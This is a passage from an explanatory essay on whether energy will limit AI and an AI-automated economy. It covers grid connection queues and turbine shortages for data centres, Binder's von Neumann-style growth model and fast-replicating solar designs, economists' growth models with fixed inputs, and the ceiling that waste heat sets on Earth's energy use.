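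Equipment is scarce too. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and buyers now wait five to seven years for many models. The shortage has roughly doubled the cost of building an efficient gas plant in the United States, to about $2,400 per kilowatt. High-voltage transformers have been taking five years or more to arrive, according to Horton's *AI is going to run out of power* (2026). Manufacturers make each one to order, so they can't simply speed up a production line.

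Horton, who used to work on energy policy for the British government, explains why these companies are reluctant to expand. American utilities added more than 200 gigawatts of power plants between 2000 and 2005, but then demand for new equipment collapsed. ABB, one of the largest transformer makers, closed factories and cut a tenth of the jobs in that business. A manufacturer that expands now could face the same losses if the AI boom ends before its new factories have paid for themselves.

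Some data-centre developers avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating their own power from gas. SpaceXAI used dozens of portable turbines at its Colossus site in Memphis, which it says it built in only 122 days. The IEA estimates that data centres may have 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power by 2030. But a site without a grid connection needs 30 to 70% more generating capacity than its demand, to cover breakdowns and sudden changes in load. Developers also have to compete for scarce turbines. Only about a fifth of the American on-site gas projects have started clearing land or building.

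Solar panels and batteries are quicker to obtain, and Horton accepts that they could power a 100-megawatt data centre. She doubts that they could serve the largest sites quickly, because a gigawatt-scale private network also needs high-voltage transformers.

Local opposition has become another major obstacle. In November 2026, American voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Mills reports that 86 projects were cancelled or seriously delayed between January and October, 76 of them because of local opposition. People object to noise and pollution from gas turbines, and to higher electricity bills. According to Arshad, a Cornell University study of four American grids found that data centres paid only 38% of the $8.25 billion in infrastructure costs that their growth caused in 2025. Building more power plants would not settle this dispute, which is partly about who should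 pay for them.

### Will power always hold AI back?

Jason Tofsky, a banker at Goldman Sachs, calls power "probably the forever bottleneck" for AI. Gillett thinks the United States has enough electricity and that the problem is connecting new plants and data centres to the grid.

The owner of a large data centre would pay a great deal to get power sooner. The Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, will cost more than $40 billion and draw up to 1.2 gigawatts. If its owners have to recover the investment in five years, before the chips are out of date, they will need over $8 billion a year. Electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour would cost about $1 billion a year, so even doubling its price would raise the total cost by only about 12%. A year's delay would cost far more. Power is therefore a binding constraint on many American data centres today, judged by what people would pay for more of it. It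 may not be the only one, since the IEA expects the shortage of memory for AI chips to continue until at least the end of 2027.

Gillett's explanation fits this shortage better than a general lack of energy does. The long queue shows that many developers want to build power plants at today's prices. Grids also have spare capacity for most of the year, because companies build them for the few hours when demand is highest. A data centre that agreed to use its own batteries or generators during those hours could often connect sooner. Utilities already offer some customers interruptible connections, and the IEA expects data centres to have 20 to 25 gigawatts of batteries by 2030.

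China's experience suggests that much faster construction is possible. It added 315 gigawatts of solar power in 2025, while the United States added 34. The technology is the same in both countries, but China has more factories, quicker permits and a grid industry that kept building. American utilities had about 25 years of little growth in demand and "got out of practice", as the grid consultant Rob Gramlich told Osmonbekov.

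Better rules for connecting to the grid would not be enough if AI's demand for power kept multiplying. Horton cites a projection that American AI data centres will grow from 5 gigawatts in 2025 to 50 in 2030, and calculates that the same pace would take them to 500 by 2035. Running constantly, they would use about 4,400 terawatt-hours a year, more than all American customers buy now. The country would need a second electricity system as large as the first, including power plants as well as wires. If demand kept growing tenfold every five years, Tofsky's "forever" would be right, because manufacturers that take five years to expand could never catch up.

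## Energy in models of an economy run by AI and robots

Economies can build machines quickly but cannot manufacture people, and doubling the machines without adding workers will not double output, because people have to run them. If AI and robots could do every job, factories could make workers too. Growth would then depend on how fast physical capital, meaning machines, buildings and power plants, could make more of itself. Metal and energy would matter much more than they do in an economy that mainly lacks workers.

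Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, roughly estimate this speed. American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the paper misprints both figures as billions). If all that value had taken the form of new factories and machines, the capital would have doubled in about two years. They expect better management by AI and round-the-clock operation to reduce this to a year or less. But the estimate leaves out the mines and power stations that supply the factories, so it can't show whether energy would limit growth.

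### An economy that copies itself

Damon Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) includes those suppliers. Binder works for the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, and the article summarises a longer technical series. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost. Binder doesn't think it exists yet.

His data come from input-output tables, in which the American government records what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Companion tables show what buildings and equipment each industry owns. From these he calculates the maximum reproduction rate, the fastest rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the method, which comes down to finding the growth rate *g* that satisfies

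*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *g* × *Kx*.

Here *x* is a list of every industry's output. *A* gives the materials each industry uses up, *D* the equipment that wears out, and *K* the capital it needs for each unit of annual output. The equation leaves nothing for consumption.

An imaginary economy with two industries shows how the calculation works. Suppose that adding one unit a year of power capacity takes 0.1 units of energy and 0.4 units of machinery, while adding one unit a year of machinery capacity takes 0.5 units of energy and 0.6 of machinery. If all output goes into growth, then

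energy = *g* × (0.1 × energy + 0.5 × machinery)

machinery = *g* × (0.4 × energy + 0.6 × machinery).

Both equations hold when *g* is 1.16 a year, so output doubles every 0.69 ÷ 1.16 = 0.6 years. If building power plants took only energy, they could multiply at 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 a year. They grow much more slowly because they also need machinery, which takes time and energy to make. Free energy would raise *g* only to 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67, because making machinery would still take machinery.

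With the real tables, Binder finds that a fully automated American economy could double its output about once a year, or in well under two years when construction delays are included. This would hardly change if robots and computers cost ten times as much, because they are a small part of what such an economy has to build. Today's economy grows much more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and most investment only replaces worn-out equipment.

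Another result in the series is that a robot economy would grow more than twice as fast with the production methods of 1947 as with those of 2017. The older methods used more labour and less capital for each unit of output, and robots would make labour cheap.

### What free energy would add

To study energy, he assumes that factories run around the clock and that nobody builds offices or anything else that only human workers need. The table compares three energy supplies under these assumptions.

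| Energy supply | Maximum reproduction rate (per year) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Present mix of fuels | 1.15 | 7 months |
| Everything electrified, with today's solar panels | 0.48 | 17 months |
| Free energy | about 1.5 | 6 months |

If the economy runs on present fuels, making energy free would raise its growth rate by about 30% and shorten each doubling by less than two months. Energy is therefore a major constraint on growth, but far from the only one. If energy were free, steel mills and machine-tool factories would limit growth instead.

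If energy were free, the solar economy would grow roughly three times as fast. A gas-fired power station is cheap to build and burns fuel that nature has already stored, whereas nearly all the cost of solar power is in building the plant. In the model, solar plants take about 1.57 years to produce as much electricity as was used to build them, including the electricity used by all their suppliers. That alone would cap growth at 1 ÷ 1.57 = 0.64 a year, not much above the whole economy's growth rate of 0.48. So energy would be close to a binding constraint on an economy that ran on today's solar panels, but not on one that burned fossil fuels.

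The 0.48 could be too high or too low. It is based on American costs, and solar plants are much cheaper to build in China. But it does not seem to include batteries, which slow growth substantially elsewhere in the series. The series also assumes that one unit of electricity can replace three units of fuel. That is about right for cars, but making ammonia takes more energy with electricity than with natural gas.

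Fossil fuels could not sustain the higher growth rate for long. He estimates that building the world's present capital took about 500 billion barrels of oil. About 1,500 billion recoverable barrels remain. Doubling the capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, including oil burned for other purposes in the meantime, and expanding it fivefold would take more than the recoverable oil that remains. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate. A robot economy would therefore have to switch to solar or nuclear power within a few doublings.

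Growth also could not reach the maximum rate straight away, because today's economy makes too few machines and too many consumer goods. In a simplified model with 71 industries, the output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Electricity output takes longest to double, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of capital. Binder expects the first doubling to take about four years and the second another two. At the American grid's recent growth rate, one doubling would take about 35 years.

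### Energy payback time

The solar economy grows slowly because its panels take so long to replace the energy used to build them. This is the energy payback time:

energy payback time = energy used to build the system ÷ energy it produces per year.

A solar panel that took 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 megajoules a day has an energy payback time of ten days. If its owner used all its output to make more panels, the number of panels could grow by at most a tenth each day. The highest possible growth rate is therefore 1 divided by the payback time, even if every input except energy were unlimited.

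Payback time differs from the energy return on investment that net-energy analysts calculate, which also depends on how long a panel lasts. A panel that repays its energy in one year and lasts 25 years returns 25 times the energy invested in it, while one that repays its energy in ten days and lasts one year returns about 36 times as much as was invested. The second panel would allow much faster growth, because its owner could reinvest the energy sooner.

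An energy payback time of about one year, typical of today's panels, would let solar capacity double every eight months. Capacity grew by 27% in 2025, a rate that would double it in about three years. The energy needed to make panels is therefore not what limits the solar industry now, and grids, finance and demand matter more.

### Solar panels that last a year

To see how short the payback time could become, Binder designed a solar power system that uses as little material as possible, with help from the AI model Claude. Its panels need to last only a year, because in an economy that doubles every few weeks, everything built up to a year earlier is a tiny fraction of the total.

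Each panel is a plastic film that a machine unrolls and staples to the ground. It contains two thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very well. The film weighs 100 grams per square metre, about a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass panel. Making a square metre takes 4.1 megajoules, and in a sunny place it produces an average of 40 watts. The film alone therefore generates as much energy as it took to make in 4.1 million ÷ 40 = 102,500 seconds, or a little over a day.

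Most of the energy used to build the system goes into equipment for moving and storing power. If the power has to travel 1,000 kilometres to the factories, cables, converters and transmission lines account for almost two-thirds of that energy. Batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron account for another fifth. The system takes 10.4 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it. It would still take 3.4 days if every production process used the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows.

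Building the factories takes energy too. In a slow-growing economy, a smelter works for decades, so the energy used to build it adds little to each tonne of metal. In a fast-growing one, most factories are new and have not produced much yet. The growth rate then has to satisfy

*g* × (*T* + *g* × *S*) = 1,

where *T* is the payback time without factories and *S* measures the energy tied up in them. Aluminium smelting, for example, accounts for 3 of the 10.4 days. A smelting cell has to run for about 16 days before as much energy has gone through it as went into building it. Multiplying the two gives a little under 50, and adding up such products for every process gives an *S* of 154. With *T* at 10.4 days, *g* comes to 0.054 a day, so the system could double in about 13 days.

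The table gives the results for four designs. Its last column also allows for the time it takes to process materials and build factories.

| Design | Energy payback time | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Power used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 9 days |
| Power used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 10 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 12.3 days | 23 days |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 10.4 days | 16 days |

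Storage shortens the doubling time at long distances because it lets power lines carry a steady flow instead of a midday peak, so they need less metal. Waits of up to 12 days between production steps would lengthen the doubling time to a month at most, and factories that need as much capital as today's would have a similar effect.

These doubling times show how fast an energy system could copy itself if robots, land and raw materials were always available, so they are upper limits on growth rather than forecasts. Robots, vehicles and computer chips have much longer supply chains, and Binder thinks they might take longer to reproduce.

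### Enough metal?

The next table shows how many million tonnes of each of six elements the system would contain at different sizes. The smallest system would supply roughly the world's present energy use. The largest would cover all the land on Earth with panels.

| Element | 18 terawatts | 100 terawatts | 1,000 terawatts | 6,000 terawatts | Reserves today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iron | 495 | 2,750 | 27,500 | 164,000 | 87,000 |
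| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,270 | 980 |
| Nickel | 5 | 26 | 259 | 1,550 | 140 |
| Tin | 0.2 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6 |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9 | 91 | 541 | 6 |
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.3 | 3 | 18 | under 0.2 |

Reserves of caesium and iodine would run out first, at between 60 and 70 terawatts. Seawater contains plenty of iodine, and engineers could probably design perovskites without caesium. Copper is harder to avoid. He expects it to run short only once panels cover most of the land, but by his own figures, present reserves would be enough for about 1,100 terawatts and all the resources he lists for 1,700, which would cover less than a third of the land. Even so, 1,100 terawatts is about 50 times the world's present energy supply, and aluminium could replace much of the copper.

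Short-lived panels could require more metal than the table shows, because it counts the metal for building the system only once. If the parts wore out every year and nobody recycled them, a 100-terawatt system would use up the world's copper reserves in 11 years. Mines also have to produce the metal fast enough, and new copper mines are slow to open.

### Objections to the design

Several parts of the system are unproven. Nobody has made this kind of perovskite panel on a large scale or shown that such a thin film would survive a year of wind and hail. Researchers have tested the batteries' catalyst for only hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. The design stores about 12 hours of power, which would last a night but not a cloudy week. Claude also estimated how much material the factories would need and how long they would take to build. In its estimates, most of the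 factories are up to six times lighter than comparable ones today, and the delivery vehicles are 19 times lighter.

One reader of the series argued that computer chips would limit growth before energy did, because chip factories are complex and slow to build. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, so it could build extra factories early. But he accepted that a shortage within a broader industry might not show up in his tables. High prices have not quickly ended the present shortage of memory chips for AI, which gives the reader's argument some support.

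Another reader asked who would buy all this output, since people do not want a new car every other day. Others answered that governments might spend without limit on an arms race or on remaking the world. Such spending could keep an automated economy growing, but this is a much more specific prediction than rapid growth in general. If demand is limited, the ceiling on growth stays the same, but the economy is less likely to come near it. A forum user who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, similarly thought Binder's work showed that explosive growth was possible but established "very little about its likelihood".

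### Can energy grow like capital?

Other models of AI and growth pay less attention to energy. Their implications for energy depend mainly on whether it is accumulable, meaning that investment can increase its supply, or fixed, like land.

If energy were fixed, the damage would depend on the elasticity of substitution. Suppose that robots made every other input unlimited while the energy supply stayed as it is. In the constant-elasticity production function, output could then rise to at most

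*s*^(−*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

times its present level, where *s* is energy's cost share and *σ* is the elasticity. The table assumes a cost share of 6%.

| Elasticity of substitution | Highest possible output, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 times |
| 0.5 | 17 times |
| 0.65 | about 190 times |
| 1 | no limit |

An elasticity of 0.1 fits sudden shortages such as the oil crises. Stern and Kander estimated an elasticity of about 0.65 over two centuries of Swedish history. A fixed energy supply would therefore stop a very fast expansion almost at once, but a slower one could go much further because people would have time to find ways to use less energy.

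Charles Jones and his co-authors apply similar mathematics to tasks instead of energy in their "weak links" models. Tasks in these models are hard to substitute for one another, so output depends heavily on the tasks that improve most slowly. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti calculate that faster automation will add only about 4% to American output by 2040 and 19% by 2060. The weak links in their model are tasks that people still do, and the model does not include energy separately. But if energy supply grew more slowly than everything else, energy would limit growth in the same way.

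Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) is also about bottlenecks but reaches a very different conclusion. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for continued growth, from supplementary work, which is not. In his model, computers eventually do all the bottleneck work, and output then grows in step with computing power. Restrepo assumes that computing power can be built up over time, so energy matters only as one of the inputs needed to expand it. If nobody could build more power plants, computing power could grow only through more efficient chips and software.

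In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) calculate how important fixed inputs would have to be to prevent explosive growth, which they define as more than 30% a year. If researchers' past productivity is a good guide, growth can keep accelerating as long as doubling all the accumulable inputs multiplies output by at least 2^0.68, or about 1.6. If cost shares stay constant, fixed inputs can therefore account for up to 32% of spending without stopping this acceleration. Energy accounts for less than a tenth today, so it would not prevent explosive growth even if its supply were fixed. But if energy is hard to replace, its share would rise as it became scarcer, and could eventually pass 32%.

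They also think people could expand the energy supply about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight reaching the Earth. Land is a tighter limit, since built-up areas could grow only about a hundredfold. An economy growing 30% a year would take 18 years to reach that limit, even if it used land no more efficiently than now. They put present energy use at 40 terawatts, about double the real figure, so by their reasoning energy use could grow even more than they estimate. They conclude that fixed inputs are "unlikely" to block explosive growth, and they put the chance of widespread automation followed by such growth this century at about even.

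*GATE* (2025), a model from the research institute Epoch AI, has a place for fixed inputs in its production function:

*Y* = *A* × *T*^(1−*α*−*μ*) × *K*^*α* × *F*^*μ*.

*T* is the work done by people and AI, *K* is physical capital, *A* is the level of other technology, and *F* is a fixed input such as land or natural resources. Users set *μ* to choose how important *F* is. Suppose *T* and *K* grow a thousandfold while the economy keeps investing the same share of its output. The growth rate then falls by about 30% if *μ* is 0.05 and by almost 90% if *μ* is 0.3.

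This equation assumes an elasticity of substitution of one between *F* and the other inputs, so a fixed input slows growth but never stops it. That probably understates the effect of a fixed energy supply. But counting all energy as part of *F* would also be a mistake, because people can build more power plants.

Davidson and Hadshar treat energy as an input that can be accumulated at first but is fixed later. They expect engineers to find substitutes for scarce materials, since the human body is a capable machine made mostly of carbon, oxygen and other common elements. Energy would then eventually limit the number of robots. If a robot used 100 watts, like a person, 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion of them. That is 10,000 terawatts, more than Binder's solar panels would produce if they covered all the land. Binder also assumes that a robot needs about 1,000 watts,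 so his figures imply a limit of about 6 trillion robots, which is still more than 700 for every person alive.

### Why growth might be much slower

Sceptics often point to how long it takes to build anything. A simple formula from the series shows how much this matters. If *r* is the growth rate without delays and all new capital takes *L* years to come into use, the actual rate *g* satisfies

*g* × e^(*g* × *L*) = *r*.

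| Delay before new capital comes into use | Growth rate, if *r* is 1.15 a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.15 | 7 months |
| 2 years | 0.46 | 18 months |
| 55 months, the median wait to join an American grid | 0.30 | 28 months |
| 10 years | 0.18 | 45 months |

Even if every investment were delayed by ten years, a fully automated economy would have a doubling time of less than four years. Slow construction alone therefore can't hold its growth down to today's rate.

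Expanding capital quickly also makes it more expensive. *GATE* multiplies the cost of new capital by 1 + *a* × *g* ÷ 2, where *g* is the yearly growth rate of the capital stock before subtracting wear and tear, and *a* is roughly the number of years in which the stock can double without serious strain. If *a* were five years, expanding capital by 100% a year would make new capital 3.5 times as expensive. Automation might lower this cost by reducing *a*.

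Regulation could limit growth as well as delay it. If a government allows only a fixed number of new power plants each year, electricity supply grows by the same amount every year instead of doubling repeatedly, and if it allows none, supply doesn't grow. Many American voters have already rejected data centres near their homes, and an economy that doubled every year would need far more land for solar farms, mines and power lines.

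Binder answers that some country would allow the robots and soon become much richer than its neighbours, which would put them under pressure to follow. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of Britain, which tried from the 1780s to stop skilled workers and machines from leaving the country. Smugglers took them abroad anyway, and Britain had given up by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu expect efforts to restrict AI to resemble the control of nuclear weapons, which has not stopped their spread, more than the regulation of nuclear power.

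That comparison seems reasonable for software, but nuclear power may be a better one for energy supply, because nobody can build a power station or a vast solar farm in secret. Many countries have limited nuclear power for decades despite its economic value. But one large country with plenty of desert and a government determined to build could expand energy supply even if others limited it. China already adds about nine times as much solar power each year as the United States.

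People would also want to consume some of what the robots made, but Binder estimates that an economy that reinvested half its output would still double every 20 months. Some jobs might remain impossible to automate, but workers could move into them from the automated ones. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

His forecast is closer to Jones and Tonetti's than it looks, because he measures physical output and they measure its value. If robots cut the price of steel and cars to almost nothing, people would spend most of their money on things that remained scarce, such as land or the company of other people. The value of total output might then grow far more slowly than the tonnage of goods. Energy use would follow tonnage more closely than value, so energy intensity could start to rise after falling for 75 years.

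## Waste heat and the ceiling on energy use

Cheaper energy eases most shortages, but it also leads people to use more, which brings the limit set by waste heat closer. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, even if it drives a car or runs a computer first.

### The Earth's heat balance

The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight and must radiate the same amount to space to keep its temperature steady. People add about 20 terawatts of heat, mostly by burning fuel. Spread over the whole planet, that is 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with about 235 from the sun.

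A warmer surface radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, use this to calculate how much the Earth has to warm to get rid of extra heat:

warming = 288 × [(1 + *H* ÷ *S*)^(1/4) − 1],

where *H* is the heat people release, *S* is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and 288 is the average surface temperature in kelvins (15 °C). Today's 20 terawatts raise the temperature by about 0.01 °C. Greenhouse gases currently add 2.7 watts per square metre, almost 70 times as much as waste heat.

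Waste heat matters more in crowded regions. *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, from the American atmospheric research consortium UCAR, gives averages of 0.39 watts per square metre for the continental United States and 0.68 for western Europe.

For human heat to reach 1% of absorbed sunlight, or 1,200 terawatts, energy use would have to grow 60-fold. The time this takes is

years = ln(60) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate).

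The table uses three annual growth rates: 2.3%, which is close to the average of the past 75 years; about 15%, the recent growth rate of data centres; and around 100%, which Binder's automated economy could eventually reach.

| Human heat, as a share of absorbed sunlight | Terawatts | Warming | Years at 2.3% | Years at 15% | Years at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,200 | 0.7 °C | 180 | 29 | 6 |
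| 10% | 12,000 | 7 °C | 281 | 46 | 9 |
| 100% | 120,000 | 54 °C | 383 | 62 | 13 |

Actual warming would probably be greater, because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground. If the Earth responded to waste heat as climate scientists expect it to respond to carbon dioxide, the 1% level would eventually warm it by nearly 2 °C, on top of any greenhouse warming.

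Balbi and Lingam discuss two thresholds. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might make ecosystems collapse. At about 42 °C of warming, the planet could start losing its water to space.

The ceiling is far above any energy use people seriously propose. If 10 billion people each used 9 kilowatts, as Americans do now, they would release 90 terawatts, or 0.18 watts per square metre. A similar comparison in the blog post *limits to clean energy* (2008), from In It for the Gold, gave about a third of a watt per square metre. Even Vernon and Dourado's "superabundance" of 40 kilowatts per person would release only 400 terawatts, enough to warm the Earth by about 0.2 °C before feedbacks.

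### Early warnings

Scientists first worried about this limit when energy use was growing much faster than it is now. The Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko warned in the 1960s that heat from human energy use could become comparable to heat from sunlight in less than 200 years. The physicist Amory Lovins put the danger less than a century away in *Thermal Limits to World Energy-Use* (1973, revised from a 1970 paper).

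Lovins compared the heat from human energy use with the roughly 40,000 terawatts that evaporate water from the Earth's surface and drive much of its weather. He suggested that people should release no more than 1% of this, or 400 terawatts. World energy use was then about 8 terawatts and growing by 5 to 6% a year, so it would reach his limit in 70 to 80 years. He admitted that the 1% figure was arbitrary and that the true limit might be ten times higher or lower. He worried most that a small warming might melt the Arctic sea ice, which might then not freeze again.

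Lovins mainly criticized the plan for a world run on cheap nuclear energy. Weinberg and Hammond had proposed a total supply of 400 terawatts, exactly Lovins's limit. He also criticized the idea of growing food with desalinated water, calculating that each person's food would take about 2 kilowatts, as much as the average person then used for everything. But he assumed that desalination would take 28 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, and good plants now use about 3.

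Lovins's forecast of growth was wrong too. Had energy use kept growing by 5.7% a year, it would now be about 150 terawatts. The astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner made the same mistake in 1975, when he assumed growth of 7% a year and expected waste heat to warm the Earth by 1 °C by about 2050. *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Mullan and Haqq-Misra, 2018) repeated his calculation with growth of 2 to 2.6% and found that waste heat would begin to contribute substantially to climate change around 2260 and might warm the Earth by 12 °C by about 2400.

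### Murphy's calculation

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, popularized the argument in *Galactic-scale energy* (2011). He assumed that energy use would keep growing by 2.3% a year, starting from 12 terawatts. After 275 years, people would need to cover all land with solar panels that are 20% efficient. After about 400 years, they would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface; after 1,350 years, the Sun's entire output; and after 2,450 years, the output of every star in the galaxy.

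Fusion would not help, because its heat would still have to leave the Earth. In *Limits to economic growth* (*Nature Physics*, 2022), Murphy calculates that the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

Murphy meant these calculations to show that growth at the historical rate must end within a few centuries, not to forecast energy use. He called his assumptions "deeply flawed" and expects growth at that rate to end much sooner, perhaps within decades, as fossil fuels decline and population levels off. His starting figure was too low, since the world used about 17 terawatts in 2011, but correcting it brings each date forward by only about 15 years. Because the growth is exponential, the dates are much more sensitive to errors in the growth rate than to errors in the starting figure or the limit.

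### Five limits and a growth rate of 15%

Robert Nachtrieb of MIT and Steven Smith of the rocket company Blue Origin bring AI into the argument. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, reduce every limit to one formula:

*t* = *k* ÷ *r*,

where *t* is the number of years until growth hits the limit and *r* is the yearly growth rate. For most of the limits, *k* is the natural logarithm of how many times energy use can multiply first. For example, a *k* of 10 leaves room for a 22,000-fold increase. The table gives their five limits.

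| Limit | What stops growth | *k* | Years at 3% | Years at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-renewable fuel | The oceans run out of deuterium, a fuel for fusion | 20 to 22 | 680 | 147 |
| Kelvin | Waste heat brings the surface to 100 °C | 10.0 | 333 | 67 |
| Renewable | People use all the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 9.1 | 303 | 61 |
| Dyson | People use the Sun's whole output | 30.6 | 1,020 | 204 |
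| Asimov | New stars are too far away to reach in time | 36 to 40 | 1,343 | 237 |

The deuterium would last 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, but only 147 years if that rate grew by 15% a year. The Asimov limit depends on the speed of light. If energy use grows by 15% a year, the volume of space that people occupy must grow at the same rate, which means its radius grows by 5% a year. Once the radius passes 20 light years, the edge would have to move faster than light.

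The algebra is sound, and the Kelvin limit is if anything too generous. *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a post on DSHR's Blog, points out that people could not survive anywhere near 100 °C. The calculation also leaves out the natural greenhouse effect, which would cut the 67 years to 62.

The growth rate is the weak part of the estimate. Nachtrieb and Smith take 15% from the recent growth of data centres but apply it to the world's entire energy supply of 633 exajoules a year. Data centres used less than 2 exajoules of electricity in 2025. At 15% annual growth from that level, energy use would reach the Kelvin limit in 106 years instead of 67.

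Such growth would also be hard to pay for. If data centres' power use grew by 15% a year, it would reach 1,200 terawatts in about 71 years. At 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, their electricity would then cost over $500 trillion a year, about half of world output if the economy had grown by 3% a year in the meantime. Electricity is only about a ninth of the yearly cost of a site like Stargate's in Texas, so the total cost of the data centres would be several times world output. Growth of 15% could last that long only if the economy grew much faster than it does now or computing equipment became far cheaper.

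Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that might slow AI's energy use first, including expensive electricity, more efficient chips and a shortage of training text. They still conclude that collecting solar energy in space is the "obvious next step". Smith's employer builds rockets and would benefit from that step, which is a reason to look closely at the growth rate they chose, though it does not affect the arithmetic.

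### Why the source matters

Using coal, gas, uranium or fusion fuel adds heat to the Earth's surface, because the energy would otherwise have stayed in the fuel. Geothermal plants also add heat by bringing it up faster than it would escape by itself. Wind turbines add almost none, because the wind's energy would have turned into heat anyway.

Solar panels are in between. Cowern and Ahn (2008), in *Thermal emissions and climate change*, calculate their effect as

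added heat = (share the ground reflected − share the panels reflect) × sunlight × area.

Suppose 100 units of sunlight fall on a desert that reflects 30 and absorbs 70. Solar panels that reflect 5 would absorb 95, so the Earth would gain 25 more units of heat than it did from the bare desert. If the panels turn 20 of the 95 units into electricity, that electricity also becomes heat where it is used, but it is already included in the 95. Each unit of electricity therefore adds 1.25 units of heat. A nuclear plant with an efficiency of one-third adds 3 units of heat for each unit of electricity.

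The next table applies this to other cases. It slightly overstates the heat from solar panels, because clouds and air would have absorbed some of the light that the ground reflected.

| Source of electricity | Heat added per unit of electricity | Electricity at the 1% level (terawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear or coal, one-third efficient | 3 | 400 |
| Fusion, half efficient | 2 | 600 |
| Solar, 20% efficient, on bright desert | 1.25 | 960 |
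| Solar, 40% efficient, on bright desert | 0.6 | 1,900 |
| Solar, 20% efficient, on darker ground | 0.5 | 2,400 |

The darker ground in the last row reflects 15% of sunlight. Even the lowest figure in the table is more than 100 times the electricity the world uses now. Solar power raises the ceiling to between two and six times the level for nuclear power, but does not remove it. Balbi and Lingam's formula gives less heat for solar power, only about 0.3 units for each unit of energy, because it assumes that panels turn all the light they absorb into useful energy. Balbi and Lingam describe this as a lower bound.

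### Reflecting sunlight

People could offset waste heat by making the Earth reflect more sunlight. At the 1% level, the planet would have to reflect 30.7% of incoming light instead of 30%. Cowern and Ahn suggest covering some dark land with a bright surface. If solar panels were 50% efficient, offsetting their heat would take a bright area about a tenth the size of the panels. They also propose panels that reflect the infrared light they cannot use. These might even cool the Earth, though the calculation assumed an idealised panel.

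Reflecting sunlight can only delay warming from waste heat. Even blocking all sunlight would offset just 120,000 terawatts of human heat. If energy use were already at the 1% level and growing by 2.3% a year, blocking sunlight would delay the problem by two centuries, and by then plants would have no light. Cowern and Ahn also consider pumping heat into the deep ocean, but this is temporary too, because the ocean eventually returns the heat.

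### Moving industry into space

Most of the heat that a factory releases in orbit never reaches the Earth. Moving industry into space would therefore raise the ceiling enormously, since the Sun gives off about 2 billion times as much energy as the Earth intercepts.

But to avoid heating the Earth, people would have to use the energy in space as well as collect it there. *Practical Applications of Cosmology to Human Society* (2014) calculates that beaming down extra solar energy equal to 4% of what the Earth absorbs would warm the surface by 3 °C. Power from orbiting panels is clean in other ways, but it would add heat to the Earth just as fusion would.

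Computing is the most natural industry to move to space, because its products can be sent by radio or laser. SpaceX has applied for permission to launch a constellation of AI data centres. Cooling them would take a lot of equipment, although Nachtrieb and Smith mention "free radiative cooling" as an advantage of space. With no air or water to carry heat away, a data centre has to radiate it all. A radiator at 60 °C gives off about 0.63 kilowatts per square metre from each side, so a 1-gigawatt data centre would need at least 0.8 square kilometres of radiators.

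Farming, heating homes and moving people around would mostly have to stay on Earth. Even in space, energy use growing at a constant rate would eventually exceed the available sunlight. At 2.3% a year, that would take about 1,330 years.

### Can output grow when energy use cannot?

If energy use has to level off, economic growth could continue only if people kept getting more value from each unit of energy. They have done so for decades, by about 1.1% a year on average. Murphy thinks these gains must end too. In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012), he recounts a dinner argument about this with an unnamed economics professor. He wrote the account from memory and warns that it favours his side.

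*Can Economic Growth Last?* (2011) estimates that overall energy efficiency can perhaps double, which would take about 70 years at 1% a year. The gains are limited because electric motors already turn about 90% of their electricity into motion, the best lamps are within a factor of three of the physical limit, and heating a litre of water by one degree will always take 4,184 joules.

After that, only activities that need very little energy could grow. Suppose half the economy depends on physical resources when their use stops growing. If total output still grew tenfold each century, that share would fall to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Food and energy would become almost free compared with people's incomes. Murphy found this absurd for things that everyone needs and nobody can produce more of. He argued that one rich person could buy all the energy and then raise the price, so energy's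 share of spending must have a minimum. The professor suggested 1%. Murphy argued that once energy reached that minimum, any further rise in income would only push up its price, and growth would just be inflation.

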